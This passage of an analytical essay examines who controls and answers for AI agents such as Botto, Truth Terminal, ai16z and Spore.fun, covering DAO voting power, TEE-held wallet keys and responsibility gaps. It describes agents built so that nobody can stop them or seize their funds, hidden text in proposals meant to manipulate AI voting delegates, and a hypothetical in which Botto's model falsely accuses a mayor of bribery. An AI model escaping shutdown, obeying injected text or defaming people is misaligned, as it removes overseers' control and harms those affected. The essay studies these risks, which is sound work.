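Much of the team's authority comes from the DAO. BIP-43a let Hudson and choobie hire and remove contributors and decide how to structure working groups. It called them the DAO's "trusted servants" and listed the amount of responsibility they carried among the proposal's disadvantages. In 2024 voters approved choobie.eth's proposal, *BIP-66*, to renew the programme and raise its budget by 17%. In their plan for the following year, BottoDAO's leaders asked for some creative autonomy for the group that produces exhibitions and merchandise, but accepted that new works by Botto would still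 need a vote.

More has probably depended on Hudson since choobie became an adviser. In spring 2026 the team promised to overhaul its governance, including decision rights, working groups and a governance council, with a first draft due by mid-May. In June it postponed the update, according to BottoDAO's *Townhall #066*.

### Who can replace the model underneath

The organisations that build Botto's image models set the terms of each new release. According to BottoDAO's plan for 2024–25, new commercial licences on the big open-source models would have exposed Botto to censorship and legal risk. This held back work on the art engine until some developers changed their terms. A developer can do little to take back an open model that people have already downloaded, so Botto can usually keep using an old model even if it cannot use the next one.

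Suppliers have more power over an agent when it uses rented language models. Botto has used models such as GPT and Claude to write descriptions, and the companies that run these models can change or retire them. The DAO can choose another supplier, but it cannot prevent either.

Replacing a language model may also change Botto more than replacing an image model does, because Botto now uses language models to reason about its work. Before the Art Basel Hong Kong fair in March 2026, Hudson told the curator Anika Meier about an installation that would run the same system on different language models and keep everything else constant. He compared the problem to the ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after all its planks have been replaced. In *Inside the BottoDAO*, Meier records his view that Botto's memory provides the continuity.

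BIP-55 was written for image models, and its conditions do not settle who may choose the language model that does the reasoning or who may edit Botto's memory. In June 2026 Hudson acknowledged that the move to language models had left governance questions unresolved. This is the weakest part of the record for an auditor, because changing the language model or the memory could redirect Botto without changing anything that token holders usually vote on.

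### Do the large holders rule?

INCA calls Botto a "functional plutocracy". It argues that most participants do unpaid work labelling images for the AI, while rich holders decide the economic rules and insiders run everything day to day. The brief compares this arrangement to a benevolent dictatorship, which it concedes may be faster than deciding by consensus.

Hudson accepts part of this. "Structurally, the DAO is a plutocratic system," he told Meier. He said that between 100 and 200 people usually vote on images each week, and that someone who used a large holding heavily could dominate the results, take a disproportionate share of the rewards and damage Botto's autonomy. He hopes holders will accept less power for the sake of an art project they want to last.

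INCA and Hudson therefore agree about the structure but disagree about whether restraint can make up for it. MannyBotto argues for BIP-100 on the grounds that many large holders do hold back. That may well be true, but any of them can stop at any time. The votes of May 2026 are not encouraging. BIP-95's cap on large holders failed, while voters approved more Voting Points for collectors who own several "Pipes", NFTs that carry voting power. In *BIP-97*, MannyBotto proposed that each Pipe should yield 1,575 points a week, where previously only one Pipe per wallet had counted. Owners must stake 1,575 $BOTTO for each additional Pipe, so the change benefits people who can afford both the extra Pipes and the stake.

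INCA goes too far in claiming that the community does not legislate. Token holders rejected BIP-78, and the team came back with a different plan. But the token count cannot show whether hundreds of people rejected the proposal or a handful of large holders did.

Members have made more practical complaints. In 2023 a member of two years argued on the forum that most members contributed little and that debates rested on opinion rather than information. The member also suspected, without offering evidence, that large holders were dealing with the team in private. The member thought some hierarchy was unavoidable and wanted the DAO to admit it by adopting a constitution, creating a vetted committee to assist the team, and clearly separating the team's decisions from the DAO's. The overhaul that the team postponed in 2026 would address many of the same issues.

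BIP-100 is the most concrete reply to the critics so far. Hudson told Meier that many holders would happily lend their votes to an art school or a museum. But the pools apply only to votes on images. Votes on budgets, rules and the Guardian's powers still depend on staked tokens, so BIP-100 doesn't change who can pass or block those proposals.

Lending also reduces the lender's rewards. In the proposal's example, a pool earns 1,000 $BOTTO in rewards. A minimum charge of 5% goes to buying and destroying tokens. If the creator keeps 30% of the rest, they receive 285 and the members share 665. A holder who cast the same points alone would keep all 1,000. Creators can set a split that favours themselves, but that gives others less reason to join.

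MannyBotto published targets for the scheme:

- Within two months of the first phase, 500 new wallets should be taking part and the average number of weekly voters should double.
- Within two months of the second phase, there should be 1,000 new wallets and three times as many weekly voters.
- Holders should delegate more than 10 million Voting Points.
- Two of the previous year's eight biggest voters should create pools.
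- A month after release, each phase should need no work except new features.

The timetable put the first phase in June and July 2026 and a wider launch in September. It is unclear whether Botto has met any of these targets. If Hudson's estimate is the baseline, doubling would mean 200 to 400 weekly voters and tripling 300 to 600.

The target for delegated points is the least informative. It has no time limit, and a holder with a million staked tokens could reach it alone in ten weeks. The proposal also recommends pools to holders who want to keep their tokens in a secure wallet and vote from a more convenient one. Their points would count as delegated even though the same person would still be casting them. The number of separate people who vote and the share of points the largest pools control would be better measures.

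### How Botto compares with other DAOs

Concentrated voting is common, and not only in financial projects like those in the European Central Bank working paper. For example, when users of the betting site Polymarket dispute whether an event has happened, holders of a token called UMA vote to decide. Weiss cites a Wall Street Journal report that a few large holders often determine the result.

Low turnout makes large holdings more powerful, as Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues (2025) show in *Voting-Bloc Entropy*. Suppose a DAO has 100 tokens, decides by simple majority, and only 50 tokens vote. Large holders cast 12.6 of those votes, all against. The other 37.4 split two to one in favour, 24.9 to 12.5. The proposal fails by 25.1 to 24.9, so holders of about one-eighth of all tokens have overturned a two-to-one majority among the other voters.

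Botto's two-thirds rule makes it harder to force a proposal through and easier to block one. BIP-100 had 2.97 million tokens in favour, so about 1.49 million against, just under 5% of the tokens staked in November 2024, would have defeated it.

Fábrega and colleagues argue that counting tokens can also hide concentration. One person can spread a majority of tokens across many wallets, and separate people can act together because they share an interest, follow an influential member or take a bribe. They propose grouping voters with similar interests into blocs and measuring how evenly power is spread among the blocs. One suitable measure is entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of votes that bloc i holds. If four independent voters each hold a quarter of the votes, the entropy is 2. If three of them always vote together, the two resulting blocs hold 75% and 25%, and the entropy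 falls to 0.81, although nobody's holdings have changed.

Interests cannot be observed directly, so the researchers estimate them from data such as voting records. An auditor could do the same with votes on Botto's proposals, but would need Botto's help to do it with votes on images. Voters share in the auction revenue, so a hundred people who want the highest price may amount to one bloc. However, Hudson describes a division between members who think like traders and members who care more about the art.

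The same researchers prove that the risk of systematic bribery rises as a DAO becomes more decentralised, because holders with little influence over the outcome have less to lose by selling their votes. Spreading votes among more people is therefore not a complete defence.

Turnout has fallen sharply at VeloraDAO, which governs a crypto trading service. According to its *GTF third quarterly report*, an average of 708 addresses took part in its first ten votes, 160 in the year to October 2024, and 49 from July to September 2025. The report still describes the DAO as healthy, citing its high level of activity. But a small team can produce many proposals, so the number of proposals is a poor measure of who controls a DAO.

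In July 2026, the DAO of the Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which gives wallets readable names, started a three-month trial that rewards active delegates and the token holders who choose them. It budgeted 90,000 ENS tokens for the trial, reasoning that a DAO is safer when active delegates hold the votes than when the votes sit in idle wallets. Botto also has a problem with idle tokens, but BIP-100 doesn't address it for votes on proposals.

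### When AI delegates cast the votes

AI delegates could solve low turnout, because an agent can read every proposal and never forget to vote. If agents had voted all 31.3 million tokens that Botto's holders had staked in November 2024, passing a proposal would have taken about 20.9 million tokens and blocking one about 10.4 million, so nobody could have taken control with a few hundred thousand.

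High turnout would then reveal much less about control. If most holders used the same service with its default settings, their agents would probably vote alike and so form one bloc, in Fábrega and colleagues' terms. Whoever ran the service could swing the result by changing the agents' instructions or model, without owning any tokens. This is most concerning where the same company supplies both the voters' agents and the model inside the AI that they govern.

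An auditor would then also have to ask who can change the delegates' code, who runs them and who can replace their model. The auditor would also need to know whether holders write their own instructions, see a vote before it becomes final, and can override it within the 72 hours. Proposals would need a new kind of review too, because an author could hide text in a proposal to manipulate the agents reading it.

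Botto has not let AI vote on proposals. The closest it has come is the trial in MannyBotto's BIP-96, in which the software names its favourite image each week but the voters' choice still wins. BIP-100 may allow AI voters, because its pools admit wallets and the specification does not require a person to be behind each one. A large holder could invite a group of AI agents to vote on the images with borrowed points, and Botto would then learn its taste from those agents.

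## Agents with their own wallets, and tokens that carry no vote

Botto's token holders have some control because written rules connect their votes to decisions about the agent. Traders have paid high prices for tokens without such rules. In early 2025 the token of ai16z, a fund presented as run by an AI, had a market value of about $2.5 billion, although its holders could only advise the AI. An agent can also have a wallet it doesn't control. Truth Terminal became known as the first AI millionaire while a person held the keys to its wallet.

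### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal is an AI agent that posts on X, often about a mock religion that grew out of conversations between chatbots. The researcher Andy Ayrey built it by training Llama 70B, an open model, on his conversations with a modified version of Claude Opus. In July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent it about $50,000 in Bitcoin.

In October 2024 somebody launched GOAT, a token named after the religion. GOAT is a memecoin, a token that people trade because a joke or an idea is popular. An X user asked Truth Terminal for a wallet address so that people could send it some. *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again)* (Lazar, 2024) reports that the agent's 1.93 million tokens were worth $1 million once the price reached $0.52. Lazar writes that nobody knows who created GOAT, though Ayrey had hinted in August at doing something similar. If the creator was a stranger, they could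 not have sold buyers a say in an agent that Ayrey ran.

Ayrey also managed Truth Terminal's wallet, as he confirmed in a post that ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder* reported. He planned to transfer the wallet to a trust or similar entity, and to leave its tokens alone until there was a transparent way to make decisions about them. People tried to trick Truth Terminal into sending them its funds, which Lazar considered pointless because the agent could act only through Ayrey.

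According to Coinlive, he later announced that a foundation had held the agent's wallets and intellectual property since early 2025. He described this as a temporary guardianship until Truth Terminal could become independent. The foundation's stated duty is to the agent, and that duty could conflict with GOAT holders' interests. If Truth Terminal needed money, for example, the foundation might sell GOAT and push the price down.

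Ayrey maintained that the agent wrote all of the posts, while Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* reports that he approved them before they went out. In CIP's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, where he appears as the "human operator", Ayrey explained that he explores different continuations of the model's text and selects among them. Both accounts can therefore be true, and he has a large influence on what the public reads even though the model generates the text.

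GOAT's price once plunged because somebody took a spelling mistake as proof that a human was writing the posts. Buyers evidently cared whether the agent was autonomous, so anyone who holds such a token has a reason to exaggerate the agent's autonomy. Ayrey held 1.25 million GOAT, worth over $800,000 at the time. He said that others had given him the tokens and that he had not traded since the excitement began, because he knew too much about how the agent worked.

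### ai16z, later ElizaOS

ai16z offered its buyers more than GOAT did, at least on paper. The programmer Shaw Walters launched it on 24 October 2024 as a venture fund led by an AI imitation of Andreessen. Its name played on a16z, the abbreviation of Andreessen's firm. It raised money on Daos.fun, a site where people buy a fund's tokens and can later redeem them for a share of its assets.

The Block's *Marc Andreessen shoutouts help AI-powered VC fund ai16z* (2024) reports that the fund held only about $1 million in assets, mainly another of Walters's tokens, when its own tokens briefly had a market value of $96.6 million. Buyers at that price got about one cent of assets for each dollar they paid.

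Holders could also try to influence the AI, though their advice was not binding. ai16z's *X Space 10-25-24* (2024), notes from a public discussion the day after launch, describes the plan. Anyone with enough tokens could pitch investments to "AI Marc" in a chat channel. The software would calculate how much it would have made from each person's past tips, and give more weight to people with good records and to people with larger holdings. The notes do not cover how the software would combine the two factors, so a large holder with a poor record might have outweighed a small holder with a good one.

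The notes place autonomous trading in the near future. They also mention futarchy, a system in which people bet on the likely results of different decisions and the market's prices determine the choice. It would let people "influence decisions but not fully control the AI", and the designers never intended to give token holders full control.

A week after launch, ai16z, later renamed ElizaOS, reported in a recap that it kept its creators' funds in a multisig, that partners ran its X account, and that an AI in sealed hardware was still a goal (ElizaOS, 2024). Protos' *Marc Andreessen’s crypto-trading AI breakthrough is human-operated* reported in October 2024 that people ran every fund on Daos.fun, including ai16z. Protos mistook the market value of ai16z's tokens for the fund's assets, but its main claim fits the project's own notes.

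Andreessen's firm objected to the name, and the project became ElizaOS in January 2025. That November it began replacing its token. For every old token, holders received six new ones and the project's treasury received four, according to Bankless' *Eliza's Ethereum Migration*. Someone with 1% of the old tokens therefore ended up with 0.6% of the new total. The supply grew by 67%, from 6.6 billion to 11 billion tokens. ElizaOS's *Tokenomics* (2025) gives the same totals but puts the growth at 40%, which is the share of the new total that did not go to existing holders.

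It is unclear how much of that share insiders received. Bankless describes the treasury as a pool that autonomous agents manage entirely. But the project's page lists allocations for its team, its foundation and private investors, which suggests people would control at least part of it. The page covers supply and release dates but does not mention a vote. Bankless also complained that the project had not explained what the token was for.

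In April 2026 Gorka Pikabea, an investor living in Spain, filed a proposed class action in New York against Walters, his company Eliza Labs, another individual and the DAO. ClaimDepot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm* summarises the allegations:

- People operated an AI that the project had advertised as autonomous.
- The new token diluted existing holders by 40% and benefited insiders.
- In November 2024 Walters publicly ruled out a new coin while working on one. When he released it, an older Eliza token lost about 87% of its value.
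- At least 3,945 wallets lost money.

The complaint cites Protos on the first point, so they are not independent sources for it. No court decided whether the allegations were true, because the parties settled. The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026) reports that Walters called the claim "ridiculous" but lacked the money to fight it. The team gave the remaining treasury and its other funds to a group of holders. The foundation began to close, and Walters ruled out further support for the token. The Defiant's *Eliza Labs' Shaw Walters Says ai16z Token Is 'Dead'* puts the token's remaining market value at about $305,000.

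The settlement is better evidence of who was in control than any of the marketing, because people were able to hand over the treasury, whatever role AI agents had played in managing it. Walters also kept the software. "I am starting over, since I own the IP," he wrote. An auditor should therefore ask who owns an agent's code and name as well as who holds its keys. If the founder owns the code and name, the token can become worthless while the agent keeps operating.

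The founders of Zerebro, another AI project with a token, face similar unproven allegations. The ABA Journal reports that a proposed class action accuses them of promoting fake AI and manipulating token markets.

### How an agent can hold a key that nobody knows

An agent with its own wallet can still be under an operator's control. Many computers running OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, now hold private keys to crypto wallets, according to Blockworks' *Crypto's final use case*. But whoever administers an ordinary computer can usually copy a key stored on it.

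A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is meant to prevent this. It is sealed hardware that runs a program so that the machine's operator cannot read or alter it. An agent can use one to get its own key:

1. A developer loads the agent's program into a TEE, often on a rented machine. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program, a short string that changes if anyone alters the code.
2. Inside the sealed memory, the program generates a private key from random numbers. It publishes the matching wallet address, but the key stays inside.
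3. The processor issues an *attestation*, a signed statement that a program with this fingerprint is running in a genuine TEE. The statement can include the wallet address.
4. Outsiders verify the signature using the chip maker's certificates. They then build the program from its published source code and compare fingerprints. If the two match, they know which program holds the key.
5. People send money to the address. When the agent decides to pay someone, the program signs the transaction inside the TEE.
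6. The program saves an encrypted copy of the key that only the same program can unlock, so that it can recover the key after a restart. Some systems instead use a key service that runs in several TEEs, which lets the agent move to another machine.

Attestation cannot show that nobody controls the program. Suppose the code downloads the agent's instructions from the developer's website every morning. The fingerprint never changes and nobody can read the key, but the developer can redirect the agent's money by editing the website. To rule this out, someone has to read the code and find every place where it accepts outside input.

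Even then, the code does not reveal what the language model will decide. Agents have become harder to check as they have become more capable. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Web 4.0*, a survey of AI agents on blockchains, that people can formally verify that a simple rule-based bot follows its specification, but current methods cannot do this for a language model with 13 billion parameters.

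An agent can also hold a key without having full control of its money. In the formal model that Xia and colleagues propose, a permission policy 𝒫 takes an agent from the set 𝒜, a transaction from the set T and the current state of the blockchain from the set S. It then allows or denies the transaction:

𝒫: 𝒜 × T × S → {allow, deny}

A smart contract could hold the agent's money and apply such a policy. It might pay out no more than $500 a day, even if the agent correctly signs a larger payment. Whoever can raise the limit then has considerable power over the agent without ever seeing its key.

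### What still depends on people

Spore.fun goes much further than Truth Terminal or ai16z in removing the operator. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) describes its population of agents, which are built with ElizaOS's open-source framework and run in TEEs on Phala Network, a decentralised service for sealed computing. Each agent issues its own token, pays for its own computing, and creates a new agent when its token's market value crosses a threshold. The new agent's settings, such as how often it posts, vary at random. By May 2026 the system had produced five generations.

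According to Hu and Rong, even the people who launched these agents cannot inspect them, seize their money or shut them down. Token buyers help to finance the agents, but Hu and Rong describe no way for them to overrule one. Their account is based on their own earlier study, so outside confirmation would be valuable.

These agents need hosting. Sealed hardware stops a machine's owner from reading the key, but the owner can still switch the machine off. An agent that can pay other hosts may keep running if it has a copy of its program elsewhere and can recover its key there. These agents also depend on the chip maker, because attestation relies on its certificates and a flaw in its design could expose the key.

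A TEE also doesn't stop a supplier from withdrawing a rented language model, a risk that Botto shares. An agent can run an open model instead, but it then needs more powerful hardware and has to wait for people to release better models.

Updates are harder to handle, because a corrected program has a new fingerprint and cannot unlock the old key unless the system has a rule for approving new versions. Whoever controls that rule could approve a version that sends them the money. A developer can avoid this risk by making updates impossible, but then nobody can fix the agent's mistakes. Before accepting that an agent has no operator, an auditor should find out whether its developer allowed updates or made them impossible.

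An agent must also earn enough to pay its bills. Spore.fun's agents reproduce only if traders value their tokens highly enough, and ai16z's collapse shows how quickly traders can lose interest. Agents that depend on public attention for income also need access to social media. Bankless reported in late 2025 that X had banned both Walters and the Eliza project. Such a ban could deprive an agent of its audience and income without affecting its wallet.

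### Should rules target the builders of the infrastructure?

Hu and Rong argue that no rule addressed to an identifiable party can work on agents of this kind. Such rules assume that authorities can identify someone responsible, detect a violation and claim jurisdiction, and that the responsible person can change what the system does. A licence required before launch depends on these assumptions as much as a fine imposed afterwards does.

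They distinguish two ways this can fail. In an *accountability gap*, the authorities cannot identify anyone to hold responsible. In an *incapacitation gap*, the authorities can find someone, but that person cannot alter or stop the system. An anonymous developer's agent on an ordinary server could have the first problem without the second.

Either gap can arise without complete decentralisation. Hu and Rong examine six layers: the model's weights, its training, the computers it runs on, the instructions and tools around it, the agent's identity and the agent's ownership. An agent might combine a model that anyone can download with rented computing and an anonymous owner. If one host refused to run it, the owner could move it to another.

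Hu and Rong's main example of an incapacitation gap is Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that mixes people's cryptocurrency to hide who paid whom. A court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison in 2024, but the contracts kept running. However, they also cite research showing that sanctions sharply reduced the amount of money passing through Tornado Cash, because intermediaries complied with them.

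Hu and Rong conclude that governance should focus on "substrate-builders", the people and organisations that build what agents run on. These include TEE makers, the communities that set a blockchain's rules, the maintainers of its core software, and certification bodies. These builders could design the infrastructure so that a forbidden action fails, instead of leaving authorities to punish it later. Under ERC-8183, a draft Ethereum standard, a smart contract holds the payment for an agent's job until an evaluator approves the work. This rule can be enforced without anyone knowing who owns the agent. Another draft, ERC-8004, would create registries of agents' identities and reputations.

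This would give the builders a great deal of power. If a chip maker had to keep harmful agents out of its TEEs, for example, it might need a list of approved programs, and everyone else using the hardware would have to get their programs onto it. Hu and Rong recognise the danger and want people to be able to understand, challenge and revise the rules, with safeguards against domination by designers or wealthy token holders. They concede that no existing proposal fully achieves this. Agents could also move to blockchains with looser rules, and the two draft standards bind only agents that use them.

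The proposal also ends up requiring rules for identifiable parties, such as chip makers and certification bodies. Hu and Rong accept this and think coordinating a small number of builders is easier than chasing anonymous owners. That is plausible for chip makers, but less so for a blockchain whose maintainers are spread across many countries.

A more basic objection is that most "autonomous" agents still have an operator. Lazar observed in 2024 that law and morality generally treat an agent as software operated by whoever deploys it, which fitted Truth Terminal well. In the ai16z case, the plaintiff's lawyers found people to sue and obtained the remaining treasury within about four months. Authorities dealing with such projects mainly need evidence of who holds the keys and who gives the instructions. DAO-governed agents such as Botto are not fully autonomous either, because token holders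 and the team can still override the software.

Hu and Rong can reply that the problem matters even if only some agents are like Spore.fun, because escaping control is getting easier. An authority could ban the launch of agents that nobody can stop, but it would struggle to enforce the ban against an anonymous developer. Hu and Rong's argument is strongest for agents that people launch anonymously and cannot later control.

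## How to tell whether anyone is accountable

The people behind Botto are easy to find. Klingemann and Hudson give interviews, and Botto's website lists its contributors. But someone harmed by Botto would also need to know whether any of them must explain what happened, and what the consequences could be if the explanation were poor.

### What accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens strictly defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, for use in judging the institutions of the European Union. The actor, a person or an organisation, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a court, parliament, auditor or journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

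The consequences can be informal. Bovens counts bad publicity as well as fines. He also includes ombudsmen, who often cannot punish anyone but can still get redress for people. The forum does not have to impose consequences, but they must be possible. Otherwise, the actor is only volunteering information.

People also use "accountable" as praise. In *Two Concepts of Accountability* (2010), Bovens separates accountability as a virtue, a quality of people who behave well, from accountability as a mechanism for calling people to account. Hudson told Meier that small groups within BottoDAO can work efficiently "while remaining accountable". A reader can test such a statement by asking which forum the groups answer to and what that forum can do to them.

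Control is broader than accountability. Someone who gives orders or sets a budget has control, but being accountable means having to explain what you did, usually afterwards. Bovens also separates accountability from participation, which includes voting in advance. Botto's weekly vote shows the software what people like, but nobody has to justify the previous week's work. BIP-103 came closer to accountability because the team disclosed that it had issued access passes without permission and asked for approval, which token holders could refuse.

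Legal liability, a duty to pay or make amends, can also exist without much explanation. The ai16z project gave up its remaining treasury in a lawsuit settlement, but no court established what had happened.

### When many people contribute

A forum needs an actor to question, but a large organisation may have too many. Dennis Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), called this *the problem of many hands*. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible.

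Bovens describes four ways for a forum to choose whom to call to account. It can treat the organisation as a single actor, start with the person at the top, make any member answer for everyone, or judge each person on their own contribution. The first three fit a DAO badly, because a DAO may not exist in law as an organisation, it may have no official head, and making any member answer for everyone could punish a token holder who has never voted.

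In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson defends judging people by their individual contributions. He argues that people are morally responsible for an outcome if they helped to cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion, though negligent ignorance is no excuse. To be responsible for a worker's mistake, an executive need only have foreseen that mistakes of that kind were likely.

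People in organisations often say the outcome would have happened without them. Suppose a Botto image wins a round by 600,000 Voting Points to 400,000. Three large holders cast 150,000 points each for it, and small voters cast the other 150,000. Each large holder can truthfully say the image would have won anyway, by 450,000 to 400,000. If this excuse worked for one, it would work for all three, and nobody would have caused the result.

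Thompson avoids this by also counting an act as a cause if it would have been necessary without other acts that were enough to produce the same outcome. If the small voters had stayed away, the image would have needed the votes of all three large holders to win. Each large holder therefore helped cause the result, although that alone does not make them blameworthy.

Thompson accepts that this approach has limits. The harm from an oil spill or a financial crisis can far exceed everything that individuals did wrong. He recommends appointing overseers with a duty to watch how the organisation works and to correct its defects or recommend changes. He acknowledges the irony of adding more hands to solve the problem of many hands, but if the overseers neglect their duty, it will be clear whom to blame for the next failure.

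### When a machine learns

Learning machines raise a different problem because they change their own rules while in use. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can sufficiently control. People normally blame a machine's operator if it worked as specified, and its manufacturer if it did not. But Matthias imagines a lift that has adapted to an office building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. Matthias thinks it would be unfair to hold the manufacturer responsible, because it could not have predicted this. When no one has enough control over a machine to be responsible for what it does, he calls this a *responsibility gap*.

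Botto also changes as it learns from votes, and nobody can predict exactly what it will make next. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that the responsibility gap still had no accepted solution. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) calls people who think the gap cannot be closed "fatalists" and people who think existing institutions can handle it "deflationists".

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, makes a strong case against the fatalists. He imagines an engineer who builds and releases an autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate its risks, and it injures bystanders. She could not have predicted its behaviour precisely, but she is still to blame for her carelessness. A gap can therefore arise only if nobody was careless or malicious, and Königs challenges those who believe in such gaps to specify when that happens. Matthias had conceded part of this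 in a footnote, where he said that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for failing to warn buyers of the dangers.

The case of MyCity, New York City's chatbot for business owners, supports Königs's argument. The chatbot wrongly told owners they could take a cut of their workers' tips. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, notes that nobody at City Hall had written code for that answer. But chatbots were already well known to invent facts, so the city could have been careless about this kind of error even if it could not foresee the particular one.

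Farrar describes how three Harvard researchers, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, classify AI systems by risk and by whether anyone can be held accountable for them. MyCity resembles a Pomeranian, a low-risk dog whose owner must fix any problems it causes. A low-risk system without a clear owner resembles a fox, which people tolerate but find hard to control. Botto could be either, depending on whether anyone is accountable for it.

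Königs gives his vehicle a single engineer to avoid the problem of many hands. Botto has many contributors and software that learns, so contributors can blame one another or the software. Thompson's advice to describe outcomes precisely helps here, because a forum can then ask which safeguard was missing and who had the authority to add it, without tracing every cause of an image.

Both problems mainly concern blame, but accountability as Bovens defines it also requires an explanation. Someone can have a duty to explain an accident even if nobody is to blame for it, just as an airline can have a duty to report a fault it could not have foreseen. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) also separate culpability from moral and public accountability.

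### If Botto defamed someone

Suppose Botto generates a portrait that looks like Clara, a small-town mayor who owns no $BOTTO. The taste model shortlists the portrait, and it wins the weekly vote. A language model then writes a description that names Clara and falsely states that she takes bribes. The work is on sale from Wednesday to Friday.

Bovens's definition yields the following questions, with one added about records:

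1. Who is the actor, and what did they do or fail to do?
2. Which forum can call on them?
3. What obliges them to answer?
4. Which records would show whether their explanation is true?
5. Can the forum ask further questions?
6. Can it judge the harm to Clara, and not just the harm to the project?
7. What can it do to the actor?

The voters have a good excuse for the false claim, because they chose the picture before the description existed, and token holders have not chosen descriptions since BIP-76. The original worry was foul language, but a model can make false accusations in polite language. If nobody now checks descriptions for claims about real people, somebody has to explain why.

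Klingemann can best explain the software because he is the only person who works on its AI code. Hudson leads the DAO and told Meier that he speaks for it in public more often than anyone else. The token holders who supported BIP-76 share responsibility for removing a human check, although they may have assumed the team would still read the text.

Botto can produce its own explanation, but that would be a poor substitute. Botto's *Artistic Direction* explains that questions to the software are "heavily gated" through Klingemann. He is not allowed to ask leading questions, and he adds missing information if an answer shows signs of error. A language model's explanation after the event may be plausible without describing what produced the accusation.

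According to *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?*, some philosophers think that AI systems could bear responsibility themselves, as organisations do. Holding Botto's software responsible would change little in practice. It has no reputation or income apart from the project's, so any penalty would fall on the DAO and its members.

Clara could complain to several forums, including BottoDAO, the marketplace SuperRare and a journalist. Each could ask the team questions, but Botto's page on its art engine does not name anyone who must answer a complaint from outside. A court could compel answers from people within its jurisdiction, though Clara would first have to work out whom she could sue.

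Token holders have the most direct power over the team. They could take back powers they had given to Klingemann or cut the team's budget, which BottoDAO put at about $40,000 to $45,000 a month in spring 2026. But dismissing Klingemann would also hurt the DAO, so a threat to do so is less credible. The team's plan to depend less on a few people would therefore improve both accountability and reliability.

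None of these forums could fully undo the publication. Botto stores a work's title, description and other details on the blockchain, along with a link to the image on IPFS, a network in which many computers can keep copies of a file. SuperRare could perhaps hide the listing, and the DAO could publish a correction, but the accusation would remain in the blockchain's history.

### Do public records make a DAO accountable?

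Anyone can follow a DAO's treasury transactions and look up votes on its proposals, which few companies would allow. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026) describes DAO governance as "unusually observable", but notes that a few people may hold the effective authority.

A DAO may be more transparent than a corporation yet less clear about who is responsible. Plöschberger, Buller and Ballandies (2026) call this the "accountability paradox" in *Governance Risks in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs)*. They explain that a public record shows what happened but does not by itself identify a responsible person or give anyone access to a court. Bovens similarly argues that openness in government gives a forum useful information but does not guarantee that any forum will examine it.

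Plöschberger and colleagues give an example from crypto finance. In 2021 voters in the lending project Compound approved Proposal 62, an upgrade that contained a bug. The bug caused the software to hand out large quantities of tokens by mistake, with a potential impact of $80 million to $90 million. The DAO had deliberately limited administrators' power to intervene, so any fix had to go through its governance process.

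In 2023 an attacker submitted a proposal to the DAO of Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixing service. It looked much like one that voters had already approved, but a hidden function let the attacker replace its code after the vote and take control of the DAO and its treasury. Voters were able to review the proposal beforehand but missed the function.

At Botto, the public records cover only part of what a forum would need to investigate Clara's complaint:

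| What the forum needs to know | Where the evidence is | Can outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|
| What Botto published | The NFT | Yes |
| Who voted to stop choosing descriptions | The vote on BIP-76 | Yes, but only as wallets |
| Who voted for the image, and with how many points | Botto's app | No |
| Why the image made the shortlist | The taste model's scores | No |
| Whether anyone read the description first | The team | Only if the team discloses it |

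The public votes show how the DAO made its rules. Outsiders cannot inspect the processes that produced the image and the accusation, a point Yu and Wohl make about the weekly votes.

Publishing the weekly votes would help to show whether a few large holders had got the portrait selected. It would not explain the accusation, because the description came after the vote. It could also encourage bribery, since anyone who paid for votes could check that they were cast as agreed. Botto could avoid this risk by giving an independent investigator confidential access to the votes, the taste model's scores and the language model's instructions. Records can support accountability without being public, as long as a forum can demand them.

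### Are token holders the right forum?

Token holders are a reasonable forum for judging how the team spends the DAO's money. They can question the team at its public townhalls and reject its next budget. According to Botto's list of townhalls, one in 2026 included a debate on contributors' accountability. Large holders would still have most of the influence over any verdict.

They are a poor forum for Clara. She can draft a proposal asking for a correction, but she cannot vote on it without staking tokens, and token holders can reject it without giving reasons. The process takes about twelve days, so if she started on the day the auction opened, the vote would end more than a week after the sale.

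Token holders would also be judging their own conduct. Some would have voted for the portrait and shared in the proceeds, so a refund or compensation could cost them money.

They do have some reason to treat her well. A scandal could damage Botto's reputation and reduce the value of $BOTTO, and Hudson told Meier that the project benefits from people's trust in Klingemann. But this incentive is strongest when the victim can attract attention, so someone less prominent than a mayor might get no response. A controversy that raised prices could even reward the DAO for leaving the work unchanged.

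Under Bovens's definition, a forum can hold an actor to account without being the actor's boss or owner, as courts and professional bodies do. So a DAO could appoint someone outside the project to hear complaints from people who hold no tokens.

Thompson argues that an overseer needs independence and knowledge, which can conflict. Klingemann knows Botto's software best, but he would be investigating his own work. An outsider would be more independent but would need the team's help to understand the system. The DAO could reduce this conflict by guaranteeing the outsider a fixed term and access to records, and by paying them in ordinary money instead of $BOTTO. It could also name a team member to check each title and description before publication, so that an investigator would know whom to question.

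An outside overseer who withheld a false description would leave the image unchanged, though some members might object that this breaks Botto's rule against human interference in the art. Botto previously let people choose descriptions as an exception to that rule, and the DAO already lets people overrule the software's choice of theme if it could damage the brand. The overseer would still be weaker than a court, because token holders could vote to abolish the post.

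## How law connects an AI agent's act to a person or organisation

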